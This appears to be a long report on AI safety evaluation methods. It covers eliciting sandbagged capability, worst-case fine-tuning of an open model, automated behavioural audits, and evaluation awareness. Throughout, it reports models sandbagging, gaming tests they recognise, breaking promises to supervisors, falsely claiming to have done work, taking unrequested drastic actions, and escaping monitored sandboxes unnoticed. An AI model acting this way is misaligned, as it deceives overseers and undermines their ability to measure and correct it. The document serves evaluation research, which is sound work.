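*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested both types again, along with four unaltered models instructed to underperform. It tried two prompting methods (giving the model five worked examples, and writing the first words of its answer for it), two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, and a new method that trains only selected parts of the model. The table gives accuracy for the better prompting method, the better kind of ordinary fine-tuning, and the new method. The first four rows are for MMLU.

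| Model | Prompting | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, told to underperform | 31% | 68% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, told to underperform | 28% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to underperform | 51% | 62% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | 73% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral base, password-locked | 58% | 39% | 52% |
| Mistral instruct, password-locked | 51% | 21% | 52% |
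| Mistral base, circuit-broken | 61% | 58% | 57% |
| Mistral instruct, circuit-broken | 28% | 34% | 39% |

Ordinary fine-tuning beat prompting in four of the eight rows and lost in the other four. For Mistral-24B and Llama, only training raised scores much. Five worked examples in the prompt lowered Mistral-24B's score from 24% to 16%. But for the two password-locked models, a tester who used only ordinary fine-tuning would have missed much of the capability that five examples in a prompt revealed.

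That seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues, who unlocked such models easily. The size of the training sets may explain part of the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues used as few as four or sixteen. Small sets also make fine-tuning erratic. Over five runs on Qwen3-32B, the accuracy of full fine-tuning varied by about 19 points either way, so a team that trained the model only once could have reached a very different conclusion.

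The new method works on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between parts of the text. Niyigaba and colleagues recorded every head's activity while a model answered 400 questions honestly, and again while it answered them badly on purpose. They linked the pairs of heads whose activity varied together most strongly, and sorted the heads into groups. When the models underperformed, heads had fewer links within their own groups. The drop was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points and appeared in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming the groups. Rewording the honest instructions changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

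They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. In all 16 combinations, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. The last column of the table comes from training a small number of new parameters at those heads. On the models told to underperform, this training gave steadier results than full fine-tuning.

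To choose the heads, testers need to observe the model both performing normally and underperforming. This is easy when the model underperforms on instruction. Niyigaba and colleagues also managed it for the locked models without the password, but a model that underperformed regardless of its instructions might show no contrast to measure. The researchers don't claim to have shown that the change in links causes the underperformance.

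### Looking for disguised sandbagging

In all of these studies, the researchers knew which models were holding back. Taylor and colleagues, at the British institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether a blue team could work this out without being told. A red team built five models for the test. Two were sandbaggers, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to look suspicious.

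The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. Prompting helped, but it also raised the scores of harmless models, and the team couldn't tell those gains from signs of sandbagging. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration of the task exposed one sandbagger that the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

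The other sandbagger, Oak, held back only on a set of hacking puzzles. The blue team ran out of time to set up training for tasks that need tools, so it trained Oak on other tasks and saw no improvement on the puzzles. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 36 points. Cedar, the sandbagger that the team caught, held back on many tasks, and training it on a single demonstration of a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. Training on related tasks can therefore help detect broad underperformance, but it did not help the team detect Oak's.

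Training raised Oak's score by 36 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so training recovered about 277% of the known gap. The training therefore did more than undo the lock. It may have taught Oak something, or brought out an ability that the password didn't unlock. The researchers also slightly inflated the score by keeping whichever stage of training did best on the evaluation itself. The higher score may be enough for a tester who wants to know what Oak can do, but the whole 36 points can't be used as evidence that Oak was sandbagging.

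Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the task itself to remove sandbagging, but are much less confident about using it to detect sandbagging. Training models to stop refusing had unlocked hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it failed in this one. Refusals fell to almost zero, but scores mostly got worse.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

In 2025 OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Earlier developers had mostly reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests, but that rate means little once strangers can retrain the model. OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. It assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good data and a computing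 budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for cybersecurity, with a command line and 264 hacking puzzles. They held back the hardest puzzles for the final measurement and blocked websites that published solutions.

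The biology version improved substantially. On one set of questions, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version outscored the human experts. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browser access. The model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training for that task. On average it scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold.

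Training added little in cybersecurity. The improvement on the hardest puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. The model mostly failed by mismanaging its time, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches. Supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several proposed actions each added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest ones, which is probably too many for someone who has to go unnoticed on a live network.

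OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI then released the model.

An attacker with the weights could either bring out existing abilities or teach new ones, so Wallace and colleagues didn't have to settle which of these their training did. They did have to match that attacker's effort, and they list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker could put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. Better scaffolds also sometimes fix the kind of failures the agent had in cybersecurity. On the other hand, the researchers retrained only their own model and compared it with other companies' open models as released,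 which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

### Three claims behind a low score

A model that still scores low after fine-tuning may lack the ability, or it may have hidden it throughout training. According to Redwood Research, to rule out the second possibility, testers have to believe that a model hiding its ability on the test would also underperform during training, that training would penalise this underperformance, and that the penalty would remove it. If any of these claims is wrong, the low score may understate the model's ability.

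The claim that underperformance appears in training is easiest to defend when testers have many tasks and split them at random, because a model that holds back on the test set will also hold back on similar tasks in training. But testers usually have few dangerous tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten, split evenly between training and testing, with a test of secret cooperation between models in the test set. If the model holds back only on that task, training doesn't address the problem. Oak did much the same with its hacking puzzles.

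A further weakness of supervised fine-tuning is that somebody else wrote the demonstrations. A model that can recognise its own writing could imitate them faithfully in training, then underperform again when it generates its own text. Redwood Research suggests mixing human passages into the model's output at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which kind of text comes next.

Training can penalise underperformance only if the demonstrations or the scorer can reveal it. A person who can't tell a model's best work from its second-best will reward both. Human demonstrations may also steer a model away from its best methods. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to copy the human approach might do worse.

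*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested this claim on mathematics, science and programming problems, using supervisors weaker than the models they trained. According to a summary from MATS, an AI safety research programme, supervised fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker, while reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to fool the supervisor. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. The method works only if the model can't tell training from real use, because a model that can may do its best in training and sandbag afterwards. In that case, the first claim would fail again.

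The claim that a penalty removes underperformance has the best experimental support. Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. each recovered hidden abilities from very few demonstrations. Redwood Research argues that a model should need few examples to learn "do not sandbag" because the rule is simple, just as it needs few to stop refusing. Jang et al. found that models built to resist reinforcement learning could do so on the tasks they targeted, but supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly restored the suppressed abilities.

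Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers built to underperform, and models that sandbag without being built to might behave differently. A password lock can be a simple rule added on top of an existing ability. To see how much that matters, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models that were locked from the beginning. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning, but still not much. A hidden ability may also be less prominent in an ordinary model, because nobody has just trained the model to show it in response to a password.

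Taylor and colleagues think real sandbaggers could be easier or harder to deal with than the models they built. One that reasons about its strategy in writing might give itself away, which their own models never did, but one that adapts to the testers' methods might hold out longer. Redwood Research would test many kinds of models built to hide abilities, since success against all of them would be better evidence than repeated success against one. No such model can cover an ability that researchers don't know how to bring out, because they couldn't lock that ability behind a password.

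Small doubts about each claim add up. Suppose testers think each of the three claims has a 90% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. All three then have a 73% chance of holding, so the testers would miss a hidden ability 27% of the time. If they started with even odds that the model had the ability, a low score after fine-tuning should lower their estimate to 21%. If they had no demonstrations of the dangerous task and trained on neighbouring tasks instead, they might give the first claim only a 50% chance, and the same score would lower their estimate only to 37%.

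## Do these skills carry over to tests of behaviour?

Fine-tuning, better scaffolds and larger token budgets all help testers find the best a model can do. Most evaluation engineering also applies to tests of what a model tends to do, but those tests have no best score to reach. If testers keep changing such a test until the score goes up, they can produce the behaviour they then report.

In the behavioural version of the broken-server test, the model is told to stay on its own machine, but a file contains the password to a neighbouring one. Suppose the model disobeys in 2 of 100 runs. A tester who sees 2% as a poor score to be improved could tell the model that the company will fail unless the site is back within the hour, and then add that nobody minds how the model does it. After a few such changes, the rate might reach 60%. In a test of skill, 60% would be the better estimate, because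 encouragement can't give a model a skill it lacks. But encouragement can give a model a motive, and pushing so hard for a behaviour that the test creates it is called over-elicitation.

Safety margins don't help much in tests of behaviour, because the error can be in either direction. The measured rate may be too high because the prompt encouraged the behaviour, or too low because the model detected the test, and testers often can't tell which.

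### How often, whether at all, and how bad

Someone who asks whether a model disobeys instructions may want to know any of three things, and each calls for different elicitation.

| Question | Suitable elicitation | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it happen in normal use? | None beyond the prompts and settings that real users have | A rate, such as 12 per 100,000 replies |
| Can it happen at all? | A wide search that steers the model towards the behaviour | A transcript, with the conditions that produced it |
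| How bad does it get under pressure? | Fixed scenarios, with the pressure raised in steps | A rate or severity at each step |

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to estimate how often a model will misbehave in normal use, which OpenAI tried on four releases of its GPT-5 series. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a sample of ordinary traffic, the share of bad replies is itself a forecast of the rate after release.

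Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and even a crude forecast would capture much of that pattern. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. On the categories that allowed a comparison, it predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system,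 which engineers can reduce.

Rare failures are a harder limit. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it, so testers have to search for it. *AuditBench* (2026) ran an automated auditor three times on each of 106 scenarios, which gave about 318 transcripts per model, and kept the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it exaggerates how often they occur. If 10 of the 318 transcripts showed deception, the rate would be 3%, but all 10 would probably be among the 50 kept, making the rate look like 20%.

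Some search tools do more to draw out the behaviour being tested. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) compares a method that writes new transcripts based on the scores of earlier ones with a method that tilts the model's word probabilities towards the behaviour. Testers set the strength of the tilt, and setting it to zero gives an ordinary test. A transcript from a strongly tilted run is an example of what to look for in real traffic, but it provides very little evidence of what the model would do without the tilt.

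Pressure tests are easiest to interpret when they include a control. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models gave harmful advice after a rude message. It used the same 12 scenarios with a polite user and a rude one, and ran each version 60 times per model. Both versions shared any artificial features of the scenarios, so those features can't easily explain a difference between the two.

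### Which skills transfer

Harness engineering carries over to tests of behaviour almost unchanged, except that bugs can make a model appear to misbehave as well as hide its abilities. For example, if a scaffold cuts off the instruction to stay on one machine, a model that logs in to a neighbouring machine is not disobeying, because it never received the instruction.

Reading transcripts matters more in tests of behaviour than in capability tests, because the outcome alone is often not enough to judge how the model behaved. A repaired website doesn't show whether the model used the forbidden password, or whether it understood that the password was forbidden. Sampling also matters more and is harder. Fifty server faults can represent server administration reasonably well, but nobody can write 50 conversations that represent everything people ask of a chatbot.

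Graders need the same validation as transcript scanners, but false alarms matter more because the behaviour can be far rarer. If a model deceives the user in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a grader that wrongly flags one honest reply in a thousand will make the measured rate about 11 times the true rate.

Several good habits from capability testing give misleading results in tests of behaviour. Choosing the prompt with the highest score measures the model's maximum rate of misbehaviour across prompts rather than its usual rate. Pass@10 counts any misbehaviour in ten attempts, so a model that misbehaves 5% of the time scores about 40%. A helpful-only model is suitable for testing whether a model knows how to attack a network, but not whether the released model would do so, because the training that removed its refusals also changed its willingness to attack. Testers who want a rate should choose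 their prompts before they see any results.

### How Petri and Bloom work

Anthropic released two open-source tools in 2025 that automate much of this. AISI used one of them, Petri, for its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra. Petri involves three models. An auditor gets a short instruction about the kind of situation to create, then plays the user, the computer and any other characters. The target is the model under test. A judge reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how concerning the behaviour was and whether the target said it suspected a test. Normally the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach, which makes Petri a search tool.

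Bloom is more of a measuring tool. Given a description of one behaviour, it works out what would count as an instance, invents scenarios, runs them and judges the results. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used it to test for self-preservation, meaning that a model acts to keep itself running or to keep its goals against the wishes of its users or overseers. Bloom was set to generate 40 scenarios and produced 36 valid ones. The researchers used the same 36 for every model so that differences between the tests wouldn't be mistaken for differences between the models. They also audited one model three times on this set to see how much its score varied by chance.

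The judge needs checking as well. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 Petri transcripts by hand and compared several judges with those labels. A judge that scored one quality per call matched the labels better than Petri's default, which scores all qualities in one call. They therefore used the one-quality judge, though it is slower, to score suspicion of being tested, and averaged the scores from two different models. All 65 transcripts had already been flagged for such suspicion, so the check can't show how many cases the judges miss elsewhere.

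### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the main threat to all of these results. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) says that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

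Testers know this mainly from the models' written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable source. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

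AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. These results measure capability, since the researchers had asked for the escapes and the omissions. AISI doesn't report how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

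In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarised OpenAI as describing the same trend, with its newer models often able to tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had earlier given transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every traditional test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. Recognising a test when asked does not mean the model will think about it unprompted. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 27% of runs on tests for scheming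 and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they notice a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempted models to cheat and added one line telling them that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

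OpenAI found the opposite in November. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

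These results are consistent with each other if models respond more to what they think a test rewards than to being tested. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour announced a test and also hinted that the test was about conduct. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, described in 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), also supports this explanation. Researchers trained copies of a late version of o3 on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its automatic grader rewarded. The model then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish its task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished work, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers used training to instil these beliefs because a statement in the prompt might itself have looked like a test.

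A tester who learns that a model suspected it was being tested still doesn't know which way to correct the result. cheema makes this complaint about Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little or nothing on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

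### Realism as an engineering problem

When GPT-5.2 identified tests, it relied mostly on obvious clues in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Engineers can remove such clues, and much recent work on behavioural tests consists of doing so.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two methods of making Petri's tests more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the target model explains what makes them look artificial, and the auditor continues with the version the copy judges most like real use. The other method puts the target inside a real coding scaffold such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those of everyday work. To measure realism, they showed the target a test transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the target couldn't tell them apart,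 it would choose the test transcript half the time.

| Target | Ordinary Petri wins | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

These gains are real, but even the best figure is only about halfway to 50%. Making a test more realistic also makes it harder to control. The more the auditor revises each step for realism, the further it drifts from the situation it was supposed to create, because the situations testers care about are often unusual. Spending on realism also leaves less money for searching. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar sum on running the auditor for 235 turns instead of 30, with rollbacks, its worst transcripts showed more concerning behaviour but looked less real.

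The realistic audits also found different faults. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst scores came largely from drastic acts that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. These acts followed the same combination of documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. That combination never arose in the realistic audits, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Sonnet 4.6, which had refused openly harmful requests, went along with harm hidden in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 claimed to have done things it hadn't.

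Agents are the hardest case, because their conversations depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using records of real coding work by OpenAI's staff. Without further help, the imitation passed for real in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5% when they gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

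Few outsiders could build this, because they lack the records. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the model's developer. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, at least for chatbots.

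### Eight benchmarks that measure three things

Behavioural testers also inherit a large stock of safety benchmarks, many of which overlap. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight of them on 192 models and analysed the answers with a method from human exams. Item response theory treats each answer as the result of the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question:

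$$P(\text{safe answer}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates models, and *σ* is the S-shaped function used for the time horizon. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers safely half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it answers safely 88% of the time when *a* = 2, but only 62% of the time when *a* = 0.5.

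Three underlying factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47%, so one score can't adequately describe how safe a model is on these tests. Two popular benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that look dangerous.

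An average over such tests counts some behaviour several times. Suppose a developer makes its model refuse more requests of every kind. The model gains 10 points on each of three benchmarks of harmful requests and loses 20 on the one for harmless questions. Its average rises by 2.5 points, although only its tendency to refuse has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the separate abilities, justifying any weights, and checking whether a new benchmark measures anything the existing ones don't.

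Duplication also lets testers ask far fewer questions. About ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to shorten safety tests. Odd patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, can also reveal some sandbagging, though the study tested this only on models that had been told to change their behaviour.

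A short test that reproduces a benchmark has the same weaknesses as the benchmark. The study doesn't show that any of the eight benchmarks predicts how a model behaves in use. They consist of single questions with short answers, which is very different from an agent working alone on a server with someone else's password. The factor names are also the researchers' interpretation of which benchmarks go together, and the researchers accept that the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

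### Does the finding belong to the model or to the prompt?

Critics of automated audits object that one language model writes a story designed to bring out bad behaviour, a second plays its part, and a third reports that the behaviour occurred, so the result may reflect the story rather than the model being tested. This objection has some merit. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an automated auditor brings out can depend on the background material the testers give it. GPT-5.5 stopped emailing regulators when the audits no longer supplied the trigger for doing so.

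AISI's July incident is the best evidence against a related excuse, that the model knew nobody was real, because the people in that incident were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation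 in its reasoning.

That rebuts the excuse better than it answers the objection about prompts. To answer that objection, testers need controls. They can rerun a scenario without the sentence they suspect and publish the rates of the behaviour with and without it. They can also build tests from failures that have already happened. OpenAI did this with incidents involving a long-running agent, and found that models which improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use.

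In the server example, the model disobeys 2% of the time with the plain instruction and 60% of the time with the threats and the deadline. How much the second rate matters depends on how many administrators write that way. If one in 200 does, then out of 10,000 repairs the model will disobey about 199 times under ordinary instructions and 30 times under pressure, for an overall rate of 2.3%. A company needs the overall rate to decide whether to release the model, and the 60% rate to decide what to warn its customers about.

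## Who has these skills, and what else do they need?

A single safety test may require a team to build a realistic network, train a model to attack it, calculate a margin of error and judge whether the attack would have worked against real defenders. Testing for dangerous capabilities became an organised activity only in 2023, so most testers learned part of the work in another profession.

### Who brings which skill

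Engineers who have run large web services are well prepared for harness work. They know how to start thousands of isolated machines, restrict what each one can reach and notice a connection that has failed silently. J.J. Allaire, who led the early development of Inspect, had founded RStudio, a company that makes programming tools for statisticians. Engineers from these backgrounds still have to learn how language models fail. A run that ends without an error message looks fine to them, but the model may have refused the task or stopped to wait for a reply that nobody will send.

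Researchers who post-train models know which prompt formats a model was trained on and what a badly tuned training run looks like. Most of them work for developers, because post-training takes expensive hardware and weights they are allowed to change. A training team can keep working until the score goes up, but a tester also has to find out how much of the rise came from luck or from hints about the test.

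People who build commercial agents are good at context management, tool design and error recovery. But they design for customers who want the agent to stop and ask before doing anything drastic, whereas capability testers usually want it to continue without asking. These skills may be less scarce than they were, since METR's general scaffolds did about as well as Claude Code and Codex on METR's software tasks.

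Statisticians and economists work out what conclusions a score can support. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that Tom Cunningham, a senior economist and former OpenAI data scientist, joined its capabilities work. Rif A. Saurous, who contributed to the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, had earlier coauthored TensorFlow Distributions, Google's software library for probability. Fithian, an outsider, re-estimated METR's time horizons with more flexible curves, and the new estimates scored better in cross-validation, which checks predictions against data left out of the fitting.

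Security specialists and biologists judge whether a model's success on a test would matter in practice. An attack that works on an undefended machine may set off an alarm on a real network, and a correct written answer may not help a novice whose experiment has gone wrong. These experts also write the rubrics and provide the human results that the model's are compared with, so a shortage of them delays the rest of the team.

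Some testers came from benchmark building. Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of the multiple-choice test MMLU, is now chief executive of Transluce, which tests models independently. Jonathan Gabor, the first author of the cheating study EvilGenie, is listed as a contributor to METR's November update. A few well-known names aren't enough to tell how common this move is.

The broken server example shows why a team needs several of these people. Suppose the agent fails because the scaffold cuts off the line that names the missing certificate. The infrastructure engineer can find that the line was cut, but may not realise that it matters. A server administrator would immediately see that nobody could make the repair without that name. A statistician might notice only that this task has a much lower success rate than similar ones, which is a good reason to ask the other two to investigate.

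### How newcomers learn and show skill

Public work is the easiest for an employer to check. A test added to Inspect Evals has to meet the collection's checklist, and it remains public. METR has paid outsiders bounties for task ideas, detailed specifications and tested tasks, and the British institute opened a bounty for new evaluations and scaffolds in 2024. Writing a task is good training because the writer has to imagine how an agent might pass without doing the work.

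Newcomers can also enter the field by analysing published data. METR releases the results behind its time horizons, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, used them to test one weak point, the treatment of human completion times as exactly known. Including failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler also noted that the doubling time might be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data could not settle. An employer could learn a lot about the writer's skills from this analysis without knowing who they are.

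Courses offer more guidance. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches programmers the engineering side of AI safety and puts its exercises online for free. In its evaluations section, students write test questions, run them in Inspect and build a simple agent. Fellowships such as MATS pair junior researchers with experienced mentors for a few months, usually to work on a project that ends in a paper.

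The evidence that these routes work is weak. Programmes can report what their participants thought of them and where they found jobs, but selective programmes often admit people who would have succeeded anyway. Suppose a fellowship accepts 30 of 600 applicants, and 20 of the 30 are working in safety testing a year later. If 15 of the 30 who narrowly missed a place have also found such work, the fellowship added about five testers. Jobs are also an indirect measure of skill. A better test would give graduates and similar people without the training the same model and tuning tasks, then compare their scores on tasks neither group has seen.

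### Ten days with o1

Skilled testers can run out of time, as METR did when it tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. METR had ten days with o1-preview and o1-mini before their release. These were OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, and they did badly in a scaffold written for earlier models. Neither did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on METR's tasks.

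The transcripts contained sensible plans but clumsy tool use. After METR changed the scaffold so that the agent generated several pieces of advice and chose among them, o1-preview caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a large gain from so little work made the measurement less reassuring. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended, so it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do.

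Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs and half of the 60 failures look fixable. Another week of work might raise the score to 42% or to 70%, and testers who have lost access can't find out which. METR could at least report that it had not established an upper bound on capability, which is more useful to a developer than a low score presented as final.

Some observers asked why ten days was too short for a team with a working framework. A framework saves much less time on a new kind of model than on one that behaves like its predecessors, and new kinds of model are the most likely to surprise people. If testers need weeks to learn how to test such a model, they may not be able to warn anyone until after its release. That is an argument for a legally required testing period, or for giving testers early versions, although an early version may differ from the one the company sells.

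METR also failed to find an upper bound in June 2026, for a different reason. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR did not have enough hard tasks ready to use to bound the model's abilities by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

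### Developers and outsiders

A developer's own testers have most of what METR lacked. They can start months before release, fine-tune the weights, read the model's unedited reasoning and ask a colleague why the model keeps waiting for permission. But if they find that the model is dangerous, their employer may be unable to release it. Even an honest team can work hard to explain away a high score and accept a low one immediately.

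Outsiders have less to lose from a high score, but they depend on the developer for nearly everything they need. They can make up for some of the missing access by asking the developer questions. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. However, outsiders have to trust the developer's answers, and the developer has a stake in the result.

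Agreements from autumn 2026 show how access and control over publication can vary.

| Assessment | What the outsider could use | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model through an API (a connection for sending it prompts), a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher | Review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
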